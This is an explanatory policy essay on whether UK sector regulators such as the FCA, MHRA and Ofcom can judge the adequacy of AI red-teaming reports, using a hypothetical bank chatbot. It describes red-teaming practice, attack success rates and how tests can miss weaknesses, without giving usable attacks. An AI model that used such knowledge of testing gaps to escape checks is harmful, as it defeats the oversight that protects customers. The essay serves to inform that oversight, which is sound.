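# Can Sector Regulators Without AI Expertise Judge Whether Red Teaming Was Adequate?

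## What red teaming is and what a regulator has to judge

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its owner learns of its weaknesses before others exploit them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term from a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through American simulations of the Soviet Union during the Cold War, to the teams that the US National Security Agency set on classified computer systems in the 1980s. AI companies later borrowed the method for language models, the programs that produce the text in a chatbot, and its meaning loosened. In computer security, a red team tries to break into a particular target, and practitioners broadly agree on what that involves. The definition is "fuzzier" in AI, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre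 at Georgetown University. An AI red team may try to pull private data out of a chatbot, but it may also play an ordinary customer in distress and watch what the chatbot replies.

Several countries have left AI oversight to sector regulators and asked them to apply general principles. Each of these public bodies supervises one industry, such as finance, medical products or communications. Under a principles-based regime, the regulator sets the required outcome or standard of conduct, for instance that a bank must treat its customers fairly, and the firm chooses how to meet it. The firm must then provide assurance, which is evidence that its system meets the standard. This evidence can come from testing, inspection or audit, and a red-team report is one example.

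Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model bought from an AI company. The AI company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The bank hires a third-party tester, a private firm separate from both, to attack the chatbot for two weeks. The tester reports a clean result, meaning that its report lists no serious unfixed weaknesses. The bank sends the report to its supervisor, whose staff know a lot about banks but little about language models. They have to decide whether the testing was good enough.

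### What goes in and what comes out

The makeup of red teams varies widely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at six public cases and found teams of hand-picked specialists, crowds recruited online or at a live event, and language models that attacked other language models. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) asks for two kinds of expertise. One person plans and conducts the attacks, knows the techniques, and is independent of the manager responsible for the product. Others know the field where the system will be used. For a healthcare product, they would be doctors, pharmacists, nurses or medical lawyers. For the bank, they would be people who have handled fraud, lending and complaints.

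Somebody then has to decide which version of the system the team will attack, which safeguards will be switched on, what harms the team will look for, how much access it will have, and how long it will get. The team might talk to the chatbot as a customer would, with no knowledge of how it works inside, or it might see the full design. It might test the live service, a realistic copy, or a development version. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found engagements that ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, so the invented bank has allowed a fairly generous amount of time.

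Red teaming produces a record of attempts. Under the Japanese guide, the testers list the scenarios they tried. For each attack that worked, they record its aim, the inputs and responses, why they counted it as a success, and whether the system's operator noticed. They also suggest remedies. The product's manager then writes a second report, which explains how the technical risk could affect the business, and draws up a plan for repairs. Many exercises also produce an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that drew a harmful response.

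A benchmark test differs from red teaming, though the two can look similar on paper. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on products that use large language models (LLMs), compares a benchmark to an exam with a fixed set of questions, a marking scheme and a score. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare models. But they cover only the failures that someone anticipated, and they suit single questions better than the long conversations that customers have. A red teamer, by contrast, changes approach in response to the model's last answer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team, worried that language models were becoming more persuasive, connected one to speech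 software to see whether it could run a voice scam from start to finish. The paper presents the exercise as a way to explore kinds of harm that existing benchmarks do not measure.

Some automated tools send a model large numbers of prepared prompts and report a percentage. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such methods blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking. A supervisor who receives a document labelled "red team" may therefore be looking at a benchmark score.

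An audit of paperwork is further from red teaming. The auditor checks whether the firm has the policies it should have and followed them. Singapore's AI Verify framework, for example, is a process checklist, and one item recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms. An auditor could confirm that item from a calendar and invoices without learning how the chatbot behaves under attack. Feffer and colleagues, in their 2024 survey, also repeat an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. This is awkward for regulators, because asking to see the report makes the exercise more like an audit.

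### Why tests of the model cannot stand in for tests of the product

The developer's own red teaming is unlikely to cover the risks specific to the bank's chatbot. IMDA treats large developers' test results as useful evidence of how likely a failure is, but those developers test a model that could be used in many different products. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another, where the possible damage is much greater. A developer will test for harms such as hate speech or help with weapons. It has no particular reason to check whether the chatbot misquotes an overdraft fee or gives a customer in arrears the wrong advice about repossession, and it couldn't check without the bank's own documents.

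The bank has also added parts between the customer and the model: standing instructions, a store of policy documents, filters on what goes in and out, and perhaps a connection to account records. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that components that are each safe can combine into an unsafe system. Sometimes the weakness has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's team found one in outdated video software inside an AI product, and no test of the language model would have caught it. If the bank has trained the model further on its own data, that training may have weakened the safeguards the developer tested. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that when an outside company runs the model, as is common, a well-tested model does not guarantee the security of the whole system.

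The bank's tests can't replace the developer's either, though that substitution fails less badly. The bank's testers usually reach the model only through the developer's interface, so they are unlikely to discover, for example, that somebody tampered with its training data. But Sinha and colleagues observe that a secure system can contain insecure parts if proper controls surround them, so a poor result for the model does not by itself mean the chatbot is insecure. A supervisor would want to see both sets of tests, but if it could have only one, it should ask for the bank's.

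Testers have not fully adapted to this. Sinha and colleagues draw on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers recorded an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the stages in which a cyber team scans the surrounding system and analyses its vulnerabilities. A bank that hires only one kind of team could easily leave either the AI component or the surrounding system untested.

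### What "adequate" means

Red teaming is adequate when capable testers did it, it covered the harms that matter in the system's actual use, and it led to fixes that someone then retested. A test that meets only two of these conditions can be worth little.

Capability depends partly on skill and partly on time. In some of the exercises that the 2024 survey examined, crowd workers under a time limit kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, which may have left harder areas untested. The right coverage depends on the product. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the usual aim as a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface", but nobody can try every input to a system that accepts ordinary language, so someone has to choose what to test. When the testing firm Prism Eval attacked Changi Airport's customer-service chatbot in a Singaporean pilot, it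 and the airport chose six priority categories, including misinformation, social engineering, hate and illegal activities. These may well have suited an airport, but a bank that copied the list would have had no category for disclosing one customer's account details to another.

The condition about repairs is the easiest for firms to neglect, because the testers have finished by the time repairs are made. A fix can open a new weakness, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and *Reality Check* (2025) suggests periodic rounds to see whether updates have undone earlier safeguards. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the exercise is merely performative unless the fixes are tracked and verified. Many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the bank may instead put a barrier around the model, such as cutting the chatbot off from account records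 until the customer has logged in. The second test then needs to cover that barrier.

In its discussion of security tests at AI companies, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that organisations often give their red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to enforce fixes. Each of these practices makes red teaming less adequate in a different way.

Nobody has settled how much of each part is enough. The 2024 survey found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming, and warned that offering it as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". It includes a long list of questions to ask before, during and after a test. Practical guidance has improved since then. The Japanese guide sets out fifteen steps, from the decision to form a team to the follow-up on repairs, and IMDA consulted more than 60 companies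 on its kit. Both explain how a firm should do the work, but neither sets a pass mark, and IMDA says no universal baseline can apply to all products.

Recent research has not closed the gap. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* finds that red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, reports that the most demanding security tests do not yet have standards that can be used across organisations. In November 2026 Feffer and colleagues concluded that two exercises nominally testing the same system for the same class of harm may have almost entirely different instructions. Part of the disagreement is about where a standard should come from. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to adopt the established rules of cyber red teaming, but their opponents think this would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. A sector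 regulator has to judge the bank's report before this disagreement is settled.

### Three judgements

To judge whether the testing was adequate, the supervisor can ask three questions that call for different knowledge: whether the process was sound, what the result shows, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Whether the process was sound depends on how the testing was done, whatever it found. An examiner can ask whether the testers attacked the chatbot that customers will use or an earlier version, who chose the list of harms, and whether anyone retested the chatbot after the repairs. Bank examiners ask similar questions about other controls. Knowledge of the sector also helps them judge coverage, so an examiner who has dealt with mis-sold loans will notice if nobody tried to make the chatbot mis-sell one. Examiners need AI knowledge to decide whether the attack techniques were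 up to date, or whether the testers had enough access to find what a determined attacker would find.

Interpreting the result is much more technical, since a clean report can come from a strong chatbot or a weak attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines when an attack success rate counts as a measurement of safety at all. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, use the example of a banking chatbot and warn that the rate misleads unless the test prompts are about banking. They add that it describes one session and may not be reproducible. The wording of the testers' instructions also matters. Feffer and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker and its method fixed, varied the instructions, and launched 22,500 automated attacks on five models. Success rates were higher when the instructions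 included examples of harm and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. The attackers were language models, so the experiment does not show how much wording affects human testers, but a supervisor would need some training to know to ask about it. Sector knowledge plays a smaller part here, mainly in deciding whether a particular answer about a mortgage was wrong.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is mostly a question about the sector. IMDA gives the example that a medical diagnosis product needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service, and expertise in language models can't determine what that level should be. Similarly, the Japanese guide has the firm's red team describe the risk to the system and the people who run the product assess what it would mean for the business. Supervisors make decisions of this kind all the time, but they need someone to interpret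 the test results first. A bank supervisor may be competent to decide that one misquoted fee in ten thousand conversations is tolerable, and still depend on somebody else to tell it whether the rate is one in ten thousand or one in fifty.

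## How a general duty becomes a request for test evidence

No British statute tells a bank to red-team its chatbot, so a supervisor that wants to see the testers' report has to base the request on a more general duty. The government states a principle, for instance that AI should be safe and robust. The sector regulator reads that principle into a duty its firms already owe, such as a bank's duty to avoid harming its customers. That duty implies that the firm must be able to show certain things. The regulator then uses a legal power to ask for the evidence, and decides whether to accept it, ask for more, restrict the product or punish the firm. Statutes and rulebooks set out the duties and powers in some detail, but they contain much less about what the firm must be able to show, which is where a regulator would need a standard for red teaming.

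### Britain's five principles

The British government set out five principles for AI in a white paper in March 2023. AI should be safe, secure and robust; suitably open and explainable; and fair. Somebody should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge its decisions and obtain redress. The principles have no statutory force, but by the time a parliamentary committee published *Governance of AI*, regulators had begun to apply them in their own sectors. A red-team report bears most directly on safety, security and robustness, though a regulator could also cite accountability when it asks who approved the chatbot's launch.

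Parliament has not passed a general AI statute since. The legislative programme of May 2026, set out in *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office), contained 37 bills and draft bills but no AI bill. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) describes the omission as notable. The programme included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would give a list of leading regulators a stronger duty to consider economic growth, let ministers issue "strategic steers" on what growth means in each field, and allow regulators to relax existing rules temporarily for supervised trials. The government says that core duties such as safety would still come first. Even so, a listed regulator that wanted a longer or more expensive red-team exercise might have to justify the delay.

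Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*). His government has often talked about testing but has not made it a general duty. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check that developers were managing those risks (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared losing access to the most advanced models, nearly all of them foreign, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law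 is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Reynolds said Britain relies on sector-based oversight for everything else (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

Most of this argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The government's AI Security Institute tests them before release if their developers agree. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objected that this arrangement is too weak. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access. It lists ten gaps in the British framework, including no independent verification of safety claims and no safety evidence before release. A bank supervisor therefore can't assume that a public body has tested the model behind a bank's chatbot.

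The government may soon make a partial exception. In October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, water and health. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the amendment, describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models. Secondary legislation and consultation would have to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and at the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill. If the clause works as Smith describes, it would come closer to a testing mandate than anything else in British law on AI. But it deals with AI as a threat to the security of essential services, so a chatbot that gives a customer in arrears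 bad advice about repossession would remain a matter for the financial regulator.

### The bank's chatbot and the Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The duty applies in the same way whether a person or a machine deals with the customer. The law firm HFW's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives the example of a firm whose AI-personalised products shut out disadvantaged customers. The firm would have to answer for that outcome just as if its staff had designed the products.

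Whether a harm was foreseeable matters a lot here. Banks now know that language models sometimes invent facts, so a bank could hardly claim that it didn't foresee its chatbot misquoting an overdraft fee. That claim might be stronger if a customer had steered the chatbot, over a long and unusual conversation, into revealing another person's balance. Red teaming documents harms that a bank might not otherwise have foreseen. This gives a careful bank a reason to test, but it also gives a cynical bank a slight reason not to look too hard, since it can't claim to be surprised by a harm it has already found. That excuse gets weaker as other banks test and the results become known.

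The bank must also be able to show that it is meeting the duty. The FCA's rules require it to monitor the outcomes its customers get, and its board must review an assessment of them at least once a year. Another rule requires firms, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them to customers. For a letter or a web page, this amounts to a demand for evidence before release, because the customer receives the same words the firm tested. But a chatbot composes its messages as it goes, so the bank can test only a sample of what it might say. The rule is also about whether customers understand a message, and a chatbot can be clear while revealing someone's account details.

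A second duty falls on individuals. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes a named senior manager responsible for each large area of a financial firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the FCA can act against the manager, but it must prove that he or she failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A red-team report helps the manager's defence, because the FCA would have to show that a reasonable manager would have commissioned a better test or read the report more sceptically. There is currently little in writing that it could cite to show this.

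Asking for the report is easier. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA demand any information or documents it reasonably needs for its work. The FCA can also require a review by a skilled person, an outside expert whom the firm usually pays. If the FCA is unhappy with what it reads, it can impose requirements on the firm, which could include taking the chatbot offline. After a breach, it can fine the firm or order compensation. But the FCA approves firms and generally doesn't approve each new tool they give customers, so the bank could launch its chatbot without sending the FCA anything.

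The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, also supervises banks, focusing on their financial soundness. In its 2023 principles on model risk, it expects banks to keep a record of their models, grade them by risk and have people independent of the developers validate them. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, reports the Bank's view that these principles are not specific to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. They are closer to red teaming than the Consumer Duty is, because they cover who checks a model and how. But a bank could validate a model's accuracy on ordinary questions without anyone attacking it.

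Neither financial regulator has ordinary supervisory power over the company that built the language model. The bank can hand over the developer's test results only if the developer has shared them. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which gives the financial regulators powers over it, and in April 2026 it expected to make its first designation decisions that year. Designation would help with a handful of very large suppliers, but the scheme focuses mainly on their resilience and was not designed to find out how a particular chatbot treats customers.

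### Medical devices

Under the regime run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), by contrast, a manufacturer must have evidence before it sells a medical device. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A program that checks brain scans for signs of stroke would qualify, but a general chatbot usually would not, even if someone asks it about a headache. Whether the regime applies therefore depends partly on how the maker describes the product.

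For the stroke program, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 turn the principle of safety into a set of essential requirements. One requires the maker to validate software according to the "state of the art", taking account of risk management and how the software was developed. The maker assembles a technical file with its risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. It certifies the lowest-risk devices itself, but for others it must go to an approved body, a private organisation authorised to certify medical devices, which examines the evidence and decides whether the product may carry the mark needed for sale. The MHRA can demand information from makers and order them to stop supplying a device, but it does not read the files for most products before they are first used on a patient.

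"State of the art" could reasonably include red teaming. If specialist testers routinely catch a class of failure in medical AI that ordinary validation misses, an assessor could call a file without red teaming out of date. But to apply the phrase, the assessor needs a settled practice to compare the file with. Ordinary medical software has one, set out in published standards on risk management and the software life cycle, but practitioners of AI red teaming have not agreed on one.

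Another weakness of certification before sale is that the product may change afterwards. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission of outside experts to recommend a new framework, and a year later the commission proposed replacing the single decision with a series of them. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), hospitals could at first use new AI models only under close supervision and tight limits, and the makers would earn fuller authorisation by showing that the models were safe in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as the device was in service. The commission also wants stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and a way for the public to look up safety information about particular devices, including adverse incidents. The government has not yet formally responded.

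Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, supports the plan, arguing that performance can change once a system is in routine use. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with findings by Microsoft's red team and others that repairs and updates can open new weaknesses. Staged authorisation would change the role of a red-team report. Under the present rules the report is one document in a file, and its date matters only at certification. Under the commission's scheme a test could justify the move from one stage to the next, and a major update would be a reason to repeat it. Supervised use can't replace the test, though, because a few hundred ordinary patients may never produce the rare combination of symptoms, or the deliberately misleading input, that a red team would try early.

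### Ofcom and the chatbots outside its reach

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers search engines, pornography sites, and user-to-user services, such as social networks, where users can encounter one another's content. Providers of search engines and user-to-user services must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and another of the risks to children if children are likely to use the service. They must keep a written record of these assessments and carry out a new one before making any significant change to the service, so a social network ought to assess the risk before adding an image generator.

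In its guidance, Ofcom tells providers to base the assessment on evidence, such as the results of product testing and the views of independent experts. A red-team report would fit either description. Ofcom also published a discussion paper on red teaming for generative AI in July 2024, with suggestions on how to do it well, but the suggestions are not binding. The Act's information powers are unusually practical for this purpose because Ofcom can require a provider to let it watch remotely while the provider runs a test or demonstration that Ofcom has specified, so it need not rely entirely on a report somebody else wrote. If a provider has broken its duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

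In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, a chatbot built by the affiliated company xAI. Ofcom asked, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The law had required the assessment in advance, but Ofcom asked about it only after the images had spread. Ofcom also said that it could not investigate the creation of the images by the standalone Grok service, because of how the Act applies to chatbots. As passed, the Act generally does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the wider web and does not produce pornography. Ofcom therefore had no risk assessment to request for such a product, however many people used it. The government later announced that it would bring AI chatbots within the Act, a plan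 the FCA welcomed in April.

### Before release or after harm

A medical device maker must have its evidence ready before sale, and for riskier devices it must also satisfy an outside certifier. A social network must assess a significant change before making it, but generally keeps the assessment to itself unless Ofcom asks for it. A bank must avoid foreseeable harm from the day it launches a chatbot, but nobody outside the bank needs to see how it concluded that the chatbot was ready.

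In practice, it matters most whether anyone outside the firm reads the evidence before customers are exposed. Only the medical regime has a regular check at that stage, and a private body does most of the reading. The FCA and Ofcom can both ask for evidence early if something such as a complaint, a news story or a firm volunteering its plans attracts their attention. Otherwise, they may not read a red-team report closely until after a failure that the red team missed. Finding the gap in the testing is much easier then than beforehand, when a supervisor must guess which of the untested harms will matter.

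None of the binding duties described here requires red teaming by name. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, which is close to red teaming in substance. But a bank that builds a chatbot on such a model does not take on that obligation merely by using it.

Financial regulators elsewhere have mostly taken the British route, with some differences in how much they write down:

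- Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents, and would expect firms to keep an inventory of their AI, grade each use by its risk and apply controls, including testing, in proportion.
- In India, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank did name red teaming. Its August 2025 report recommended structured red teaming throughout the life of an AI system, more often and more thoroughly where the risk is higher, with extra rounds when threats or systems change. These were recommendations to the central bank, and a committee report does not bind banks.
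- Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024 and then, in its National AI Plan of December 2025, chose to rely on existing laws and regulators. Its prudential regulator already has a binding standard on information security. It requires financial firms to test their security controls systematically and to have skilled and functionally independent specialists do the testing.
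- American bank regulators long relied on model risk guidance from 2011, which called for "effective challenge" of a model by informed people who were free to criticise it. They replaced it in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of the new version, on the ground that both were changing quickly. An American examiner looking at a bank's chatbot must therefore fall back on general expectations of sound risk management.

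The American omission is a little surprising, since examiners need the most help with language models. The Australian standard doesn't mention AI, but it is more useful to an examiner. It legally requires testers to be skilled and independent, at least when they test security controls, and an examiner can check both without knowing how a language model works.

### The charge of "wait and see"

After an inquiry lasting almost a year, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, accused them in January 2026 of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Its main complaint was that regulators had left firms to work out how existing rules applied, which gave them "little practical clarity" and could put consumers at risk. The committee wanted the FCA to publish detailed guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on senior managers' accountability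 for harm caused by AI, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). It also wanted AI-focused stress tests, and the designation of major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties. It did not ask for a separate AI regime, as HFW notes. The committee accepted that the duties could stay general as long as regulators explained how they applied to AI.

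The replies came out in April. The Bank of England rejected the phrase "wait and see" and cited its model risk principles, its monitoring of firms' use of AI and the inclusion of AI in its supervisory priorities for the year. The FCA referred to a 2024 document explaining how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules apply to AI. The Treasury said existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of technology. These are fair answers to the charge of inactivity, but they are weaker on the complaint about clarity. Monitoring helps the Bank of England see what firms are doing, but it doesn't help a bank judge whether two weeks of red teaming is enough.

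Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the regulator's review of AI in retail finance and published his report in July 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) sets out its seven recommendations. The review would leave the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime unchanged, and none of the firms consulted argued for changing the accountability model. But firms said they were unsure how to provide evidence of good outcomes when an AI system adapts its behaviour to each customer. The review recommended that the FCA explain how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, strengthen its expectations about evidence, and stop relying solely on firms' and suppliers' own assessments of how their systems behave. It also warned that validating a model once is no longer enough for general-purpose AI. The FCA then published examples of good and poor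 practice in October.

The review treats personal accountability as an important restraint on firms that might otherwise see fines as a cost of growing quickly. The government plans to halve the overall burden of the senior managers' regime and focus it on the most senior people. These aims are compatible if the cuts are to paperwork. For red teaming, though, the people who know whether anyone retested the chatbot probably work two or three levels below the named executive. A lighter regime could make it harder to trace what they knew and whether they passed it on.

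### For and against principles

The best argument for principles is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The International Regulatory Strategy Group, a financial industry body that HFW quotes, warns that prescriptive rules risk being "out of date by the time they are written". Some of the evidence regulators use is already out of date. The Mills Review notes that surveys from two years earlier largely ignored agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A red-teaming rule drafted then would probably have required banks to test what a chatbot says but not what it does, such as moving money. The duty to avoid foreseeable harm covers both without a change of wording.

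Principles also let each regulator apply what it knows about its sector. The Tony Blair Institute's joint position paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) credits the sector approach with being "adaptable and grounded in context", but warns that many regulators lack resources and powers. A central AI rule would have to anticipate every relevant difference between a bank's chatbot and a program that reads brain scans, or ignore those differences. This argument assumes that sector regulators understand the businesses they supervise. The government's notes on the Regulating for Growth Bill report that only about one in five businesses say regulators support innovation or understand them well enough to give tailored advice. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because the notes were written to promote a change in how regulators behave and firms have reasons to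 complain about their regulators. It still counts against the idea that sector knowledge will fill the gaps a general principle leaves.

The case against principles is that nobody can say in advance how much testing is enough. One bank might spend six months on red teaming because it fears an investigation while another buys two weeks, and both can say they have met the same duty. The FCA would find it hard to fault the second bank before something went wrong. Afterwards it would have to show that the bank's steps were unreasonable, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what other banks do. If most of them test badly, bad testing starts to look reasonable. A principle that relies on industry practice therefore works best where that practice is already good, which is not yet true of AI red teaming.

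Specifying what the evidence must contain, while leaving the attack methods open, would help more than just naming red teaming in the rules. Exercises called red teaming vary so widely that a firm could satisfy a rule that only named it by doing very little. A regulator could require the firm to state which version of the product the testers attacked, how independent they were, which harms they looked for and why, and what happened when someone retested the fixes. These requirements would still apply when the models change, and the FCA or Ofcom could put them into guidance under the duties they already enforce.

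## What expertise the regulators have and can borrow

Sector regulators vary in how much AI expertise they have. Ofcom employs dozens of machine-learning specialists, while Britain's equality regulator has had roughly the same budget since 2012. Expertise also covers several abilities, and a regulator judging a red-team report needs some of them more than others.

### Running, reading and commissioning a test

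Running a red-team test is the hardest of these. If the FCA ran its own attacks on the bank's chatbot, it could check a tester's claims directly. But it would need people who know current attack techniques, can adapt the software that automates them, and practise often enough to keep up as the models change. It would have to compete for them with AI developers and testing firms, which can usually pay more.

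Reading a red-teaming report critically takes less expertise than running the tests. The reader has to notice gaps, such as testers never having had access to the connection between the chatbot and customers' accounts, and know what to ask next. People who have run such tests will probably do this best, but an examiner with some training and a specialist to call could do a good part of it.

A regulator can also commission a test, but it must know what to ask for. The nuclear industry calls an organisation that can do this an "intelligent customer". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator of a nuclear site to remain one even when contractors do the specialist work. The operator must understand why it needs the work, specify it, supervise the contractor and review the result technically. The FCA would need similar abilities if it ordered a skilled person's review of the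 chatbot.

A regulator with few specialists still needs technical expertise to commission red teaming, since the nuclear definition includes technical review. A supervisor who can't read a red-team report can't tell whether one it ordered was worth the money either. Commissioning does let the supervisor choose what the testers look for, and knowledge of banking is a real advantage in making that choice.

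### What the public figures show

Ofcom has given the clearest count of its experts. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that it had around 100 technology experts and around 60 in AI and machine learning (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). He did not say whether the 60 were among the 100. He called the pace of change Ofcom's biggest challenge, but said it had the resources to keep up. Three weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the same committee that Ofcom had greatly increased its hiring of machine-learning engineers (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

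Sixty specialists is a lot for a regulator assumed to have no AI expertise, but Ofcom estimates that the Online Safety Act covers about 150,000 services, or roughly 2,500 per specialist. That ratio overstates the workload, since most of those services will never produce a red-team report. However, Breeze described many of the smaller providers as quite risky, so Ofcom can't focus only on the well-known ones.

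The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is in a much weaker position. It enforces equality law across the economy, so a chatbot that gave worse answers to customers from one ethnic group would concern it as well as the FCA. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the February hearing that its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. She said this amounted to a 35 per cent cut, and she expected only a small cost-of-living increase in the coming year. The commission had also taken on extra work over that time, such as gender pay gap reporting.

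Stephenson said the EHRC had strong powers to gather evidence, including the data behind a system it suspected of discriminating, but too little capacity to use those powers. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its spending review, but she said it never did so with the EHRC. By late February the government had announced an AI capability fund for regulators, which may help. But a one-off grant would be less useful than a permanent budget, because the EHRC would have to keep paying any specialists it hired.

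The nearest current figure for the FCA's AI expertise is the headcount of a whole division. The FCA's *FTE staff numbers at 31 March by directorate* lists 597 full-time-equivalent staff in data, technology and innovation in 2025/26, up 13 per cent in two years. Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510* (2026), drawing on the annual report, gives 578, about a tenth of the group's headcount. Judging by its name, the division probably includes many people who manage databases or keep the FCA's own systems running and have never tested a language model.

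A House of Lords report on large language models had earlier credited the FCA with more than 75 data scientists. That is closer to the right measure, but it dates from early 2024 and depends on what counts as a data scientist. In *FOI11250*, a freedom of information request to the FCA, the requester proposed counting anyone who codes in a language such as Python or R to analyse, model or present data, and asked which departments and grades they worked in. That definition would include an analyst who charts mortgage arrears. The departments matter because a specialist who never meets the FCA staff supervising a particular bank will not help them much with its chatbot.

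The FCA seems to keep its staff. Only 6 per cent chose to leave in 2025/26, the lowest share since it was founded. That is encouraging for a regulator that wants to train examiners over several years, but the figure covers all staff, and AI companies may find it much easier to hire away the few who could run a red-team test.

Neither the MHRA nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appears to publish a comparable count of AI specialists. A count for the MHRA would be less informative than it seems, because private approved bodies review the technical files for most of the riskier devices. The FDA reviews many devices itself. By 2025 it had authorised more than a thousand that used AI, so its reviewers have probably had more practice judging evidence about AI than those of any other sector regulator. But most of these devices analyse medical images, and reviewing a program that looks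 for one disease on a scan only partly prepares someone to assess a chatbot that can talk about anything. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare device reviewers, but their work also depends on other staff.

The broadest evidence comes from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre. Of the 130 regulators surveyed, 47 per cent named a lack of AI and machine-learning talent as a key issue, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. That figure comes from a part of the survey about regulators' own adoption of AI, so it doesn't show that half of them can't supervise AI. A regulator might lack engineers to build a fraud-detection tool and still have two people who can read a red-team report. Among financial firms, 41 per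 cent cited talent as an obstacle, so on this measure regulators are only slightly worse off than the companies they supervise.

Most of the regulators said they were constrained in monitoring AI in the financial sector, particularly by limited expertise or resources and too little technical experience. They were also well behind financial firms in using AI themselves. Forty per cent of the regulators were still exploring AI and 2 per cent had reached the most advanced stage of use, while 40 per cent of firms were in the two most advanced stages. Examiners who have used language models at work and seen them fail should find a report about those failures easier to follow.

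The Cambridge centre recommends that regulators adopt their own AI agents so they can monitor and test at the speed of the firms' systems. This could reduce the need for specialists. An examiner might ask a language model to find the gaps in the bank's red-team report and get a useful list in minutes. But the examiner would still need a way to know what the model had missed, and they already have that problem with the report.

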